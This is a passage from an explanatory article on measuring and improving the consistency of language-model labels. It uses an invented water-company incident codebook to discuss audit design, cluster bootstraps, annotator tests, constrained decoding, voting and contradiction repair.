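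Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. A bettor could exploit the inconsistencies in a model's answers for a guaranteed profit, which ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy correlated at 0.91, although their accuracy differed little, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its remaining incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar add that coherent forecasts can still be wrong, since someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Results also depend on how difficult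 the consistency check is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that consistency and accuracy can diverge. The researchers took 1,587 questions and had a model write related ones, such as questions about the opposite outcome or a broader version of the event. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answered each question separately, and the researchers then tried several ways to reconcile the answers.

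| Method | Brier score | Violations, outcomes that must sum to one | Violations, narrower and broader events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model reconciles forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy the least, and one of them reduced it. The trained model used the forecaster's reasoning as well as the forecaster's probabilities, and without the reasoning the model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

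Improving accuracy may be the better route to consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training models on the outcomes of their forecasts reduced contradictions, even though the training didn't target consistency. One would expect this, since perfectly correct answers can't contradict each other.

### Agreement Without Alignment

If models disagree because a codebook is vague, an obvious response is to rewrite the vague parts until they agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this on rubrics, the written criteria for scoring a text. The model that edited the rubrics never saw human labels. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) scored 400 news summaries (SummEval), 1,000 items from medical conversations (HealthBench) and 360 chatbot replies (USR), all of which people had already rated.

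1. The researchers divided the rubrics into 75 clauses, and the judges applied each relevant clause to a fifth of the texts.
2. For each quality under assessment, they selected the clauses that divided the judges most, up to five and never more than half.
3. An editor, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote these clauses. It saw the texts that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave, and some clauses also gained examples.
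4. The judges scored the remaining texts with the old and new rubrics.

Almost any edit might raise agreement, so the same editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses that the procedure had not selected. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests.

| Agreement | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
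|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, with humans | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, with humans | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR, with humans | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. Macro-F1 measures agreement with humans for HealthBench, and a rank correlation measures it for the other two datasets, so the human-agreement rows are not comparable across datasets.

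On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), but agreement with the experts showed no clear change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Neither kind of agreement changed statistically significantly on the other two datasets. Only 15% of the HealthBench test items involved a rewritten clause, so a large effect there was unlikely. On all three datasets, agreement with humans was lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, though the differences could be due to chance.

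Han and Kim suggest that the editor may resolve an ambiguity differently from the human raters. Suppose it rewrites "widespread" in the incident codebook as "more than 1,000 people", and every judge now labels the pump incident "serious". If the company's experts meant 10,000 people, the judges now all agree on the wrong label.

The test was somewhat unfair to the new rubrics, because the human raters had worked from the original ones. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a codebook, people also used the new version, and they agreed with each other more. Three of Han and Kim's judges came from the same model family as the editor, which may have made them more likely to interpret its wording the same way. Agreement between judges did not make each judge more repeatable. On the summaries, Claude Opus 5.5's scores differed between repeated runs 8.6% of the time with the original rubric and 11.3%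 with the rewritten one.

They advise using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement can also help locate errors in individual records. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a well-known way to do this for free-text answers. They sample ten answers to a question, group those that imply each other, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and Errica and colleagues' sensitivity score is also based on it. Classification labels don't need to be grouped by meaning, and ten matching labels have an entropy of zero.

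The usual measure of such a signal is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one. Assigning warning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that counted each different phrasing as a different answer.

Entropy measures how spread out the labels are, not whether they are right. Suppose a model gives one incident the right label 90% of the time and another incident the wrong label 90% of the time. Both sets of labels have the same entropy, and in either case five samples all match 59% of the time. If the model always gives the wrong label, more samples won't reveal any disagreement, and a majority vote can't correct the error. A model's stated confidence may have the same weakness, since it tracks the model's own reruns better than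 people's labels. Pass^k counts a repeated error as a failure, but only because it uses reference labels.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later work has measured it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The second figure is low almost by definition, because matching answers have the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated sampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

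A model's answers can often agree even when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from a small model to each medical exam question. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

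Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors rarer, but the remaining errors are harder to find by asking again because they are more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Across the tests, reasoning reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong more often than right from 37% to 14%. But when the 8-billion-parameter model gave two wrong answers to the same GPQA question, they matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. The difference went the same way in all ten comparisons.

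Other comparisons can catch some errors that repetition misses. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that, for a small model, changing the order of the answer options gave a more useful warning signal than comparing the model with a compressed copy of itself. Comparison with a different model may help more. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

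Wang and colleagues challenged each unanimous answer by retrieving documents that might contradict it and asking the model again. The model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones, depending on the test. A changed answer was therefore a useful warning that the original was wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

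## How to design a consistency test

Suppose the water company has logged 10,000 incidents and wants a language model to label future ones. The company first runs an audit, a planned set of queries it uses to measure every kind of consistency on the same records and to compare the model's labels with people's. All the company's figures below are invented.

### The AAPOR criteria

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) task force on the use of AI, gives four criteria for evaluating AI tools.

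| Criterion | Question | In the incident audit |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the tool target the intended task, or only a similar one? | Whether "serious" means what the codebook says |
| Performance | How well does it do that task? | Agreement with reference labels |
| Sensitivity | Do results change when the prompt, data, procedure or model varies slightly? | Wording invariance, and local stability for irrelevant fields |
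| Reliability | Are the substantive results the same when the process is repeated under the same conditions? | Repeatability, now and in later months |

Validity comes first because a high score on the wrong task means little. The task force does not set universal thresholds but tells researchers to set their own before using the tool.

For this audit, the company also has to count flips in individual labels, because the task force defines reliability in terms of estimates and conclusions. It has to add a test of coherence too. The task force doesn't make coherence a separate criterion, although it suggests looking for implausible combinations of answers when a model simulates survey respondents.

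### Write down the expected results

Before sending any queries, the company writes down its three constraints and the results it expects from its two single-field tests. One test changes the unit number, and the other adds an injury to a five-minute outage. If the company wrote down its expectations after seeing the results, it would be tempted to explain away each flip.

The company also writes four versions of the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends varying only features that don't matter to the question, such as the order of the definitions, the role given to the model and the output format. The versions shouldn't be nearly identical, because that would hide how much wording matters. Before any data are collected, two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent, checking them against borderline incidents as well as clear ones.

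### Choose the records

The company can audit 300 records. If only 200 of its 10,000 incidents are probably serious, a simple random sample would contain about six of them. The company therefore uses the fields in each record to sort the incidents into three groups, and samples 100 from each. Sorting by the model's labels would miss the serious incidents that the model labels harmless.

Each sampled record's weight is the number of incidents in its group divided by the number sampled. The last column shows how often severity differs between two wordings.

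| Group | Incidents | Sampled | Weight | Severity differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly not serious | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 1% |
| Near a boundary | 800 | 100 | 8 | 25% |
| Probably serious | 200 | 100 | 2 | 45% |

The unweighted average of these rates is 23.7%, which greatly exaggerates the problem. The weighted average is 0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 25% + 0.02 × 45% = 3.8%.

### Cross the wordings with the runs

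The company sends every record with every wording five times. If one call returns all four labels, this takes 300 records × 4 wordings × 5 repeats = 6,000 requests. A separate call for each indicator would take 24,000. Testing two single-field edits of each record, each sent five times with one wording, adds 3,000 requests to the 6,000.

In this crossed design, the company tests every wording on the same records. If it tested each wording on a different set of 75 records, it couldn't tell whether a difference in the classifications came from the wording or from the incidents.

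Each record now has 40 pairs of runs that share a wording and 150 pairs that don't. Pairs with the same wording measure random variation, so subtracting their disagreement rate from that of the other pairs isolates the effect of the rewording. For a yes-or-no label with probability p under one wording and q under another, the expected difference is:

disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within them = (p − q)²

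If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, two runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time, while two runs with the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average. The difference of 9 percentage points is the square of the 0.3 gap between the two probabilities.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this to several sources of variation at once. Kishore demonstrates it on simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing, with four prompts, three models and five runs. It splits the variance of the scores into V, the real differences between texts, and the parts due to prompts (P), models (M), their combination (C) and runs (R) that change how the texts rank. If a researcher averages over a prompts, b models and c runs, the reliability of the ranking is:

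V / (V + P/a + M/b + C/(ab) + R/(abc))

With V = 1.089, P = 0.052, M = 0.154, C = 0.072 and R = 0.108, a single score has a reliability of 0.74, although repeated runs agree with an alpha of about 0.93. Five runs of the same prompt and model raise reliability only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models. The formula assumes numeric scores, so the comparison of pairs suits unordered labels better.

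For a smaller audit, Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable task designs on the same items with the same model, then repeating the comparison for each model under consideration. They also advise reporting the model version, prompt, format, temperature and date.

### Why 6,000 answers are not 6,000 cases

Suppose the company checks a constraint on 300 independent records to which it applies and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out only rates above about 1%. With 100 records and no violations, the limit is 3%, and with 20 it is 14%.

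Repeating the queries barely lowers these limits because answers about the same record tend to be alike. If a model always gives a record the same label, 20 answers contain no more information about other incidents than one does. For answers grouped by record, the design effect on the variance of an average is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per record, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that comes from differences between records. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ICC for 16 models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never. The median ICC was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have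 been for predicting performance on new problems.

If the incident labels had the same ICC, five runs on 300 records would produce 1,500 answers with about as much information as 377 independent ones. Even unlimited runs would raise that number only to about 403. The company needs repeated runs to measure repeatability, but Zhou and colleagues found that two or three are enough to estimate the ICC roughly. With three runs instead of five, the same 6,000 requests would cover 500 records.

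To get honest intervals, the company can resample whole records, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 records at random from each group's sample, allowing repeats. Each record brings all its answers with it.
2. Calculate every measure again with the weights.
3. Do this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Records can also depend on each other, for example when one storm causes 30 outages. The company should then resample storms first, then the outages within each storm. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses this two-stage procedure on 53 clusters of cases. Dependence can matter even in a large test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrected for the similarity of questions on the same subject and found that 12,032 questions were still too few to tell apart the models in five or six of the nine neighboring pairs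 among ten top models.

The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no violations, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. In that case, the company should use the limit based on (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of independent records.

### Set a tolerance

The company can base its tolerance on costs. Suppose a person can check an incident reliably for $20, and failing to report a serious incident costs $2,000 on average in fines. If the model misses a serious incident with probability p, relying on its label costs p × $2,000. That is cheaper than a check only if p is below:

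$20 / $2,000 = 1%

If a wrong priority label costs $100 and a check costs $20, the tolerance is 20%. A contradiction that a program catches costs only the $20 check, so the company may accept a hundred contradictions a year. The tolerance should be much lower if contradictory labels would go straight to the regulator.

An error tolerance also limits how often two runs can disagree. If each incident has only one correct label, the runs' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. A group therefore fails if two runs differ on more than 2% of its incidents, because their average error rate must then exceed 1%.

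Passing is harder, because the upper end of the interval has to be below the tolerance. Showing that the model misses fewer than 1% of serious incidents takes about 300 serious incidents with no misses. The archive has only about 200, and even if the model got all of them right, the upper limit on its miss rate for future incidents would be 1.5%. People should therefore keep checking the incidents that are probably serious, even if the audit finds no misses.

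### Read the results

The table shows the weighted results for severity, with 95% intervals in the last column.

| Kind of consistency | Comparison | All incidents | Incidents labeled "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Two runs, same wording | 97.0% agree | 70% agree (63–77%) |
| Wording invariance | Two runs, different wordings | 96.2% agree | 55% agree (47–63%) |
| Local stability | Unit number changed | 96.9% agree | 69% agree (61–76%) |
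| Local stability | Injury added to a five-minute outage | 91% change to "serious" | – |
| Coherence | "Serious" but not reportable | 0.3% violate | 15% violate (9–22%) |

The results in the column for all incidents look good only because serious incidents are rare. Each run labels about 200 of the 10,000 incidents "serious", but another run with the same wording gives that label to only 140 of those 200. The two runs therefore disagree on 120 (46%) of the 260 incidents that either run labels "serious", far above the 2% limit. Strong overall results can hide poor consistency on rare categories, just as Rothschild and colleagues warn that they can hide poor accuracy.

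Rewording lowers agreement by less than one point overall but by 15 points for "serious". The company should calculate an interval for this drop directly from the resamples, because both figures come from the same records. Changing the unit number has almost no effect beyond the usual variation between runs.

A vague codebook can't explain the 9% of cases in the injury test that lacked the expected change. The conditional rate of 15% is more informative about coherence.

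### Compare the labels with people's

The company still needs reference labels to find mistakes that the model makes consistently. It asks three trained employees to label the 300 records independently, without seeing the model's answers, and to settle their disagreements afterwards. It keeps both the original and the settled labels.

Reference labels can also show what the mistakes have in common. Kishore's simulated model scores rose more with text length than the human scores did. All the checks of reliability and agreement looked good, and the bias appeared only in a comparison of text length with the gap between model and human scores.

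The employees will disagree on some records, so the company may ask whether the model is at least as good a labeler as one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for this that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
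2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of a model, and the suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

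A useless labeler can pass the test when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 95 of 100 incidents are harmless and the employees agree on all 100. A program that always answers "no" ties on 95 and loses on five, so its rate is 0.95 and each employee's is 1.00. With a margin of 0.2, the program only has to beat 0.80, so it passes without finding any harmful incidents. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. The five harmful incidents would then count as much as the other 95, and the program would fail with a rate of 0.50.

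The procedure uses one label per item from one combination of model and prompt, so it doesn't test repeatability, wording invariance, local stability or coherence. A pass applies only to that combination. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the procedure to grading student answers. At least one combination passed for 90 of 103 criteria, but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested passed. Each indicator also needs its own test. Calderon and colleagues found that models passed on color but struggled with shape in a set of skin images.

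A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works even when different people label different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by less than 10%. The program that always answers "no" would fail because the employees agree perfectly, which makes the allowed increase zero.

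Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning. They passed in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods, but choosing the best method afterwards gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On the one dataset with independently known answers, nine combinations were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

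Both procedures compare the model with people, so neither can detect mistakes that the model and the people share. Passing also means less when the people agree little with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random labels began to pass when alpha among the people fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Test a new prompt on new records

After results like these, the company will want to revise its prompt. Checking the revision by rerunning the incidents that went wrong, along with a few that went right, can be misleading.

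In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) had GPT-4o-mini decide whether listings from two online shops described the same product. The model was wrong on 67 pairs that a simple word-matching rule got right. Shrestha then told the model to treat shared product codes as strong evidence of a match, and tested this new prompt on those 67 pairs and 50 controls. The new prompt fixed 28 of the errors and caused an error on only one control. On the full set of 2,194 pairs, however, the F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.914 because the model missed more true matches.

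Weighting the small test would have shown that the new prompt might add more errors than it fixed. The original prompt was right on about 2,086 pairs. If the controls were typical of these, one new error in 50 would mean about 42 new errors overall, compared with the 28 that the new prompt fixed. The actual result was worse, with about 68 more errors overall. The test was also too small to show that the change was safe, because one failure in 50 controls is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

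Repeating the questions would not have helped. In a separate test of 200 pairs, the model's answers matched 99.7% of the time across five runs. The water company should develop its new prompt on one set of incidents and audit it on a fresh, weighted sample.

### When to repeat the audit

A new model version, prompt, codebook or data format calls for a new audit. New kinds of incidents do too, because good results on pump failures may not carry over to chemical leaks. Rothschild and colleagues also recommend continued monitoring while a system is in use.

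Between audits, the company can relabel the same 300 records once a month with one wording. Two runs in the original audit differed on 3% of severity labels after weighting, so some changes are normal. If the difference is clearly larger, or if the share labeled "serious" changes, the company should compare the new labels with the reference labels before deciding what caused the change. As the task force notes, labels may also shift because a model has become more accurate.

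## Ways to make labels more consistent

If the audit finds too many flips or contradictions, the water company can change how it gets its labels. The cheapest change is to ask the model for fewer labels.

### Labels that code can work out

Priority follows from severity, so a program can look it up instead of the model assigning it. Most of the incident form can be filled in this way. Harm is "yes" exactly when severity isn't "none". An incident is reportable if it is serious or lasted over 24 hours, and the record already contains the duration. The company therefore only has to ask the model for severity. Code can also assign some severity labels, because any injury makes an incident serious. The model then only has to label incidents without injuries, where it must judge whether an outage was prolonged or widespread.

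Labels derived in code from the severity label are always consistent with each other, provided the code matches the codebook, and they flip only when the severity label does. However, a wrong severity label now makes the harm and priority labels wrong too, and there is no contradiction between labels to reveal the mistake. To help catch such mistakes, a company can still ask the model about harm in a separate call and compare the answer with the derived label. Accuracy may hardly change, since in the trial assessments by Gemini 3.1 Pro, derived labels matched the experts' labels only about three percentage points more often than the model's own labels did.

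Code can also standardize the record before the model reads it, by converting every duration to hours, putting the fields in a fixed order and leaving out the unit number. Records that differ only in these ways then produce identical prompts, so the differences can't affect the label. Any remaining flips between them come from random variation, which greedy decoding on a deterministic server would remove. The risk is that the code deletes something relevant, as it may by leaving out the unit number if unit 4 supplies a hospital.

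### Output schemas and constrained decoding

A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted output. Constrained decoding enforces it while the model writes. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how one tool, Outlines, turns the schema into a state machine that tracks the output so far and which tokens may come next. The decoder masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, then rescales the rest. If "minor" has a probability of 0.5, "serious" 0.3 and the forbidden word "moderate" 0.2, the first two become 0.625 and 0.375.

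A schema can also rule out contradictions. If the company offered the five allowed combinations of labels as the only options, the model could not return any others. The labels could still be wrong. For example, the model could return "no", "none", "no" and "low" for an incident that injured ten people.

Masking can't make a right answer less likely under certain conditions, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove. For a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, the probability of the right answer becomes:

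P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z₁ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ is the total at the second, and so on along the right answer. No Z exceeds 1, so dividing by them cannot make the right answer less probable. Removing the other tokens also cannot make greedy decoding lose a right answer it would have produced, because a permitted token that was already the most probable remains so.

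The proof assumes that the schema permits the right answer. If the regulator exempts some serious incidents but the schema doesn't, the model can't label those incidents correctly. The proof also doesn't cover schemas that change how the model reasons.

In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, models reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracted the answer. Restricting that answer to exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models had to reason inside a JSON field instead, four of the six did clearly worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this drop to the change of prompt and format, not to the masking of disallowed tokens.

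Other tests found large losses in accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short puzzles to three models with fewer than two billion parameters. A strict schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the lost answers had been in a form that software couldn't use, so the share of usable correct answers fell by only one percentage point. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

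In a second test by Ray, a small model turned requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, with or without the enforced schema, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the decoder permitted exactly what the model would have written without the schema, masking alone can't explain the drop, and something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the permitted spacing or field order.

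Constraining the output can also make large models less accurate. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut that of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. It is probably safest to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final labels. An "unclear" option also helps, because without one the constraints can force the model to choose an ordinary label, hiding the useful information that it couldn't tell from the record.

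### Voting over runs

Majority voting improves repeatability. The company sends the same prompt several times and keeps the most common label. In the pump example, a single run at temperature 1 has a 66% chance of giving "minor". The chance that "minor" gets more than half the votes is 73% with three runs, 78% with five and 90% with 15.

If the right label is "serious", voting makes the final label less likely to be correct. A single run returns "serious" 24% of the time, but a majority of 15 runs returns it only about 1% of the time. Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, so it can't remove a bias that every run shares.

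Two models with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from a majority vote over repeated runs. Suppose the first model has a 70% chance of being right on every record. A vote of 15 runs raises its accuracy to 95%. The second is always right on 70% of records and always wrong on the rest, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. Two runs per record can distinguish the models, because both runs are right on 49% of records for the first and 70% for the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this idea to put upper and lower limits on the gain from voting. In some of its tests, the runs were too similar for voting to help much. In others, the lower limit on the gain was more than half a percentage point.

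*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses the same limit as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of two runs have an average correlation of 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 3.3. The study gave each run a different reasoning strategy to make the errors less alike, but this didn't help. Changes to the prompt moved the score by two points at most, while a larger model from the same family scored eight points higher.

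A few votes may be enough. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a model judged whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Using three votes instead of one raised its correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven votes did worse than three. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to use more than three votes.

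Voting on each indicator separately can also create contradictions. Suppose each of seven runs gives labels that are consistent with each other, and three runs label severity "none", two "minor" and two "serious". Harm is then "yes" by four votes to three, but the most common severity is "none". The company can avoid this by voting only on severity and deriving harm from it.

### Voting over wordings and models

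Voting can also make labels less sensitive to the prompt's wording if each vote comes from a different wording. On Liu's question-sorting task, agreement between two sets of GPT-4o mini labels rose from 71% with single prompts to about 95% when each label was the majority from ten prompts. Accuracy rose by about 9%, and the cost was ten times as high.

The 95% figure may be too high. Liu had only 20 prompts, so two groups of ten will share some unless they are chosen not to overlap, and a shared prompt contributes the same label to both groups. One author also wrote all 20 prompts, so they may share a bias. Voting does not remove a bias common to every wording, a problem Liu calls "stubborn consistency".

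Different models have less in common than different runs of the same model, but they still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

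That comparison understates the value of voting a little, because nobody can identify the best model without reference labels. A vote may beat a typical model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that a majority vote across models agreed with individual human coders better than the average model did, by 0.07 in Krippendorff's alpha. Taking the majority of the human coders instead gave a similar gain of 0.08. However, a vote can override a defensible minority reading. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that votes across models matched human majorities well for clearly defined categories but less well for subjective ones such as satire.

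### Repairing contradictions

Voting doesn't stop separate calls from contradicting each other, but a program can repair the contradictions afterwards. Fellegi and Holt's rule for questionnaires was to change as few answers as possible. Suppose serious incidents must be reported, but one is labeled "serious" for severity, "no" for reportable and "high" for priority. Under this rule, the program would change reportable to "yes", because changing the severity would require changing the priority too.

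The rule assumes that most labels are right and that errors are unrelated. It also produces ties. If harm is "no" and severity is "serious", changing either label removes the contradiction, so the program needs an estimate of which label is more likely to be wrong.

Later systems therefore weighted the answers. Cheng and colleagues describe how ConCoRD, introduced in 2022, works:

1. A model proposes several candidate answers to each question, with probabilities.
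2. An entailment model estimates which pairs of answers support or contradict each other.
3. A weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the best compromise among weighted logical conditions, picks the set of answers with the highest total score.

BeliefBank also adds the model's related answers to the prompt and asks the question again. Maieutic Prompting (2022) has the model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then uses a solver to choose the most consistent set of explanations. LoCo-LMs (2025) applies the rules during training instead, which encourages coherent answers but can't guarantee them.

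The incident codebook already lists its constraints, so the company doesn't need an entailment model to find them. Suppose one call gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 for harm, and a separate call for severity gives "serious" 0.6, "minor" 0.1 and "none" 0.3. The most probable labels are "no" for harm and "serious" for severity, which contradict each other. If the company treats the two calls as independent, it can score each pair of labels by multiplying their probabilities.

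| Harm | Severity | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | serious | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 | yes |
| yes | minor | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | yes |
| yes | none | 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 | no |
| no | serious | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | no |
| no | minor | 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 | no |
| no | none | 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 | yes |

Repair picks "yes" and "serious" because that pair has the highest score of the allowed pairs, 0.27. The scores of the three allowed pairs add up to 0.48, so this pair has 56% of the total. If the company doesn't keep that percentage, the repaired labels will look as certain as any others.

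Constrained decoding could give the opposite result. If the model answers the harm question first, greedy decoding selects "no", and the schema then permits only "none". The mask can't change the first label, whereas repair compares whole pairs of labels.

Repair depends on well-calibrated probabilities, which means, for example, that labels with a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Suppose the model is overconfident, and incidents like this one are serious only 49% of the time and harmless 41% of the time. The scores become 0.2205 for "yes" and "serious" and 0.2255 for "no" and "none", so the repair should have chosen "no" and "none". If a model is always more overconfident about severity than about harm, repair will keep changing correct harm labels to match incorrect severity labels. The company can check calibration against reference labels.

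Separate calls are also less independent than this calculation assumes. If two calls share a misreading, multiplying their probabilities counts it twice. Repair guarantees that the labels are coherent but, as with the reconciled forecasts, it may not make them much more accurate.

### Training on paraphrases

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. Training can make the model more consistent, as it did for the judge that Liao and colleagues trained on 57 rules, but it can also teach the model to ignore differences that matter.

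In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained small models to give the same answer to paraphrased questions. Two other models each paraphrased a set of multiple-choice questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the questions where Llama was right in every order for one or two of the three versions, but not for all three. In training, the small models had to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the same option was still right.

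The study measures how much accuracy varies between the three versions of each question. The table lists the published scores, converted from a logarithmic scale to average standard deviations.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
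| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Variation fell in five of the six cases, but Llama became less accurate at mathematics. Llama's gain in consistency may also be overstated, because the test contains only questions on which the original Llama was inconsistent, and almost any change to the model could make it look more consistent on them. The other two models provide a fairer test, and their gains were smaller.

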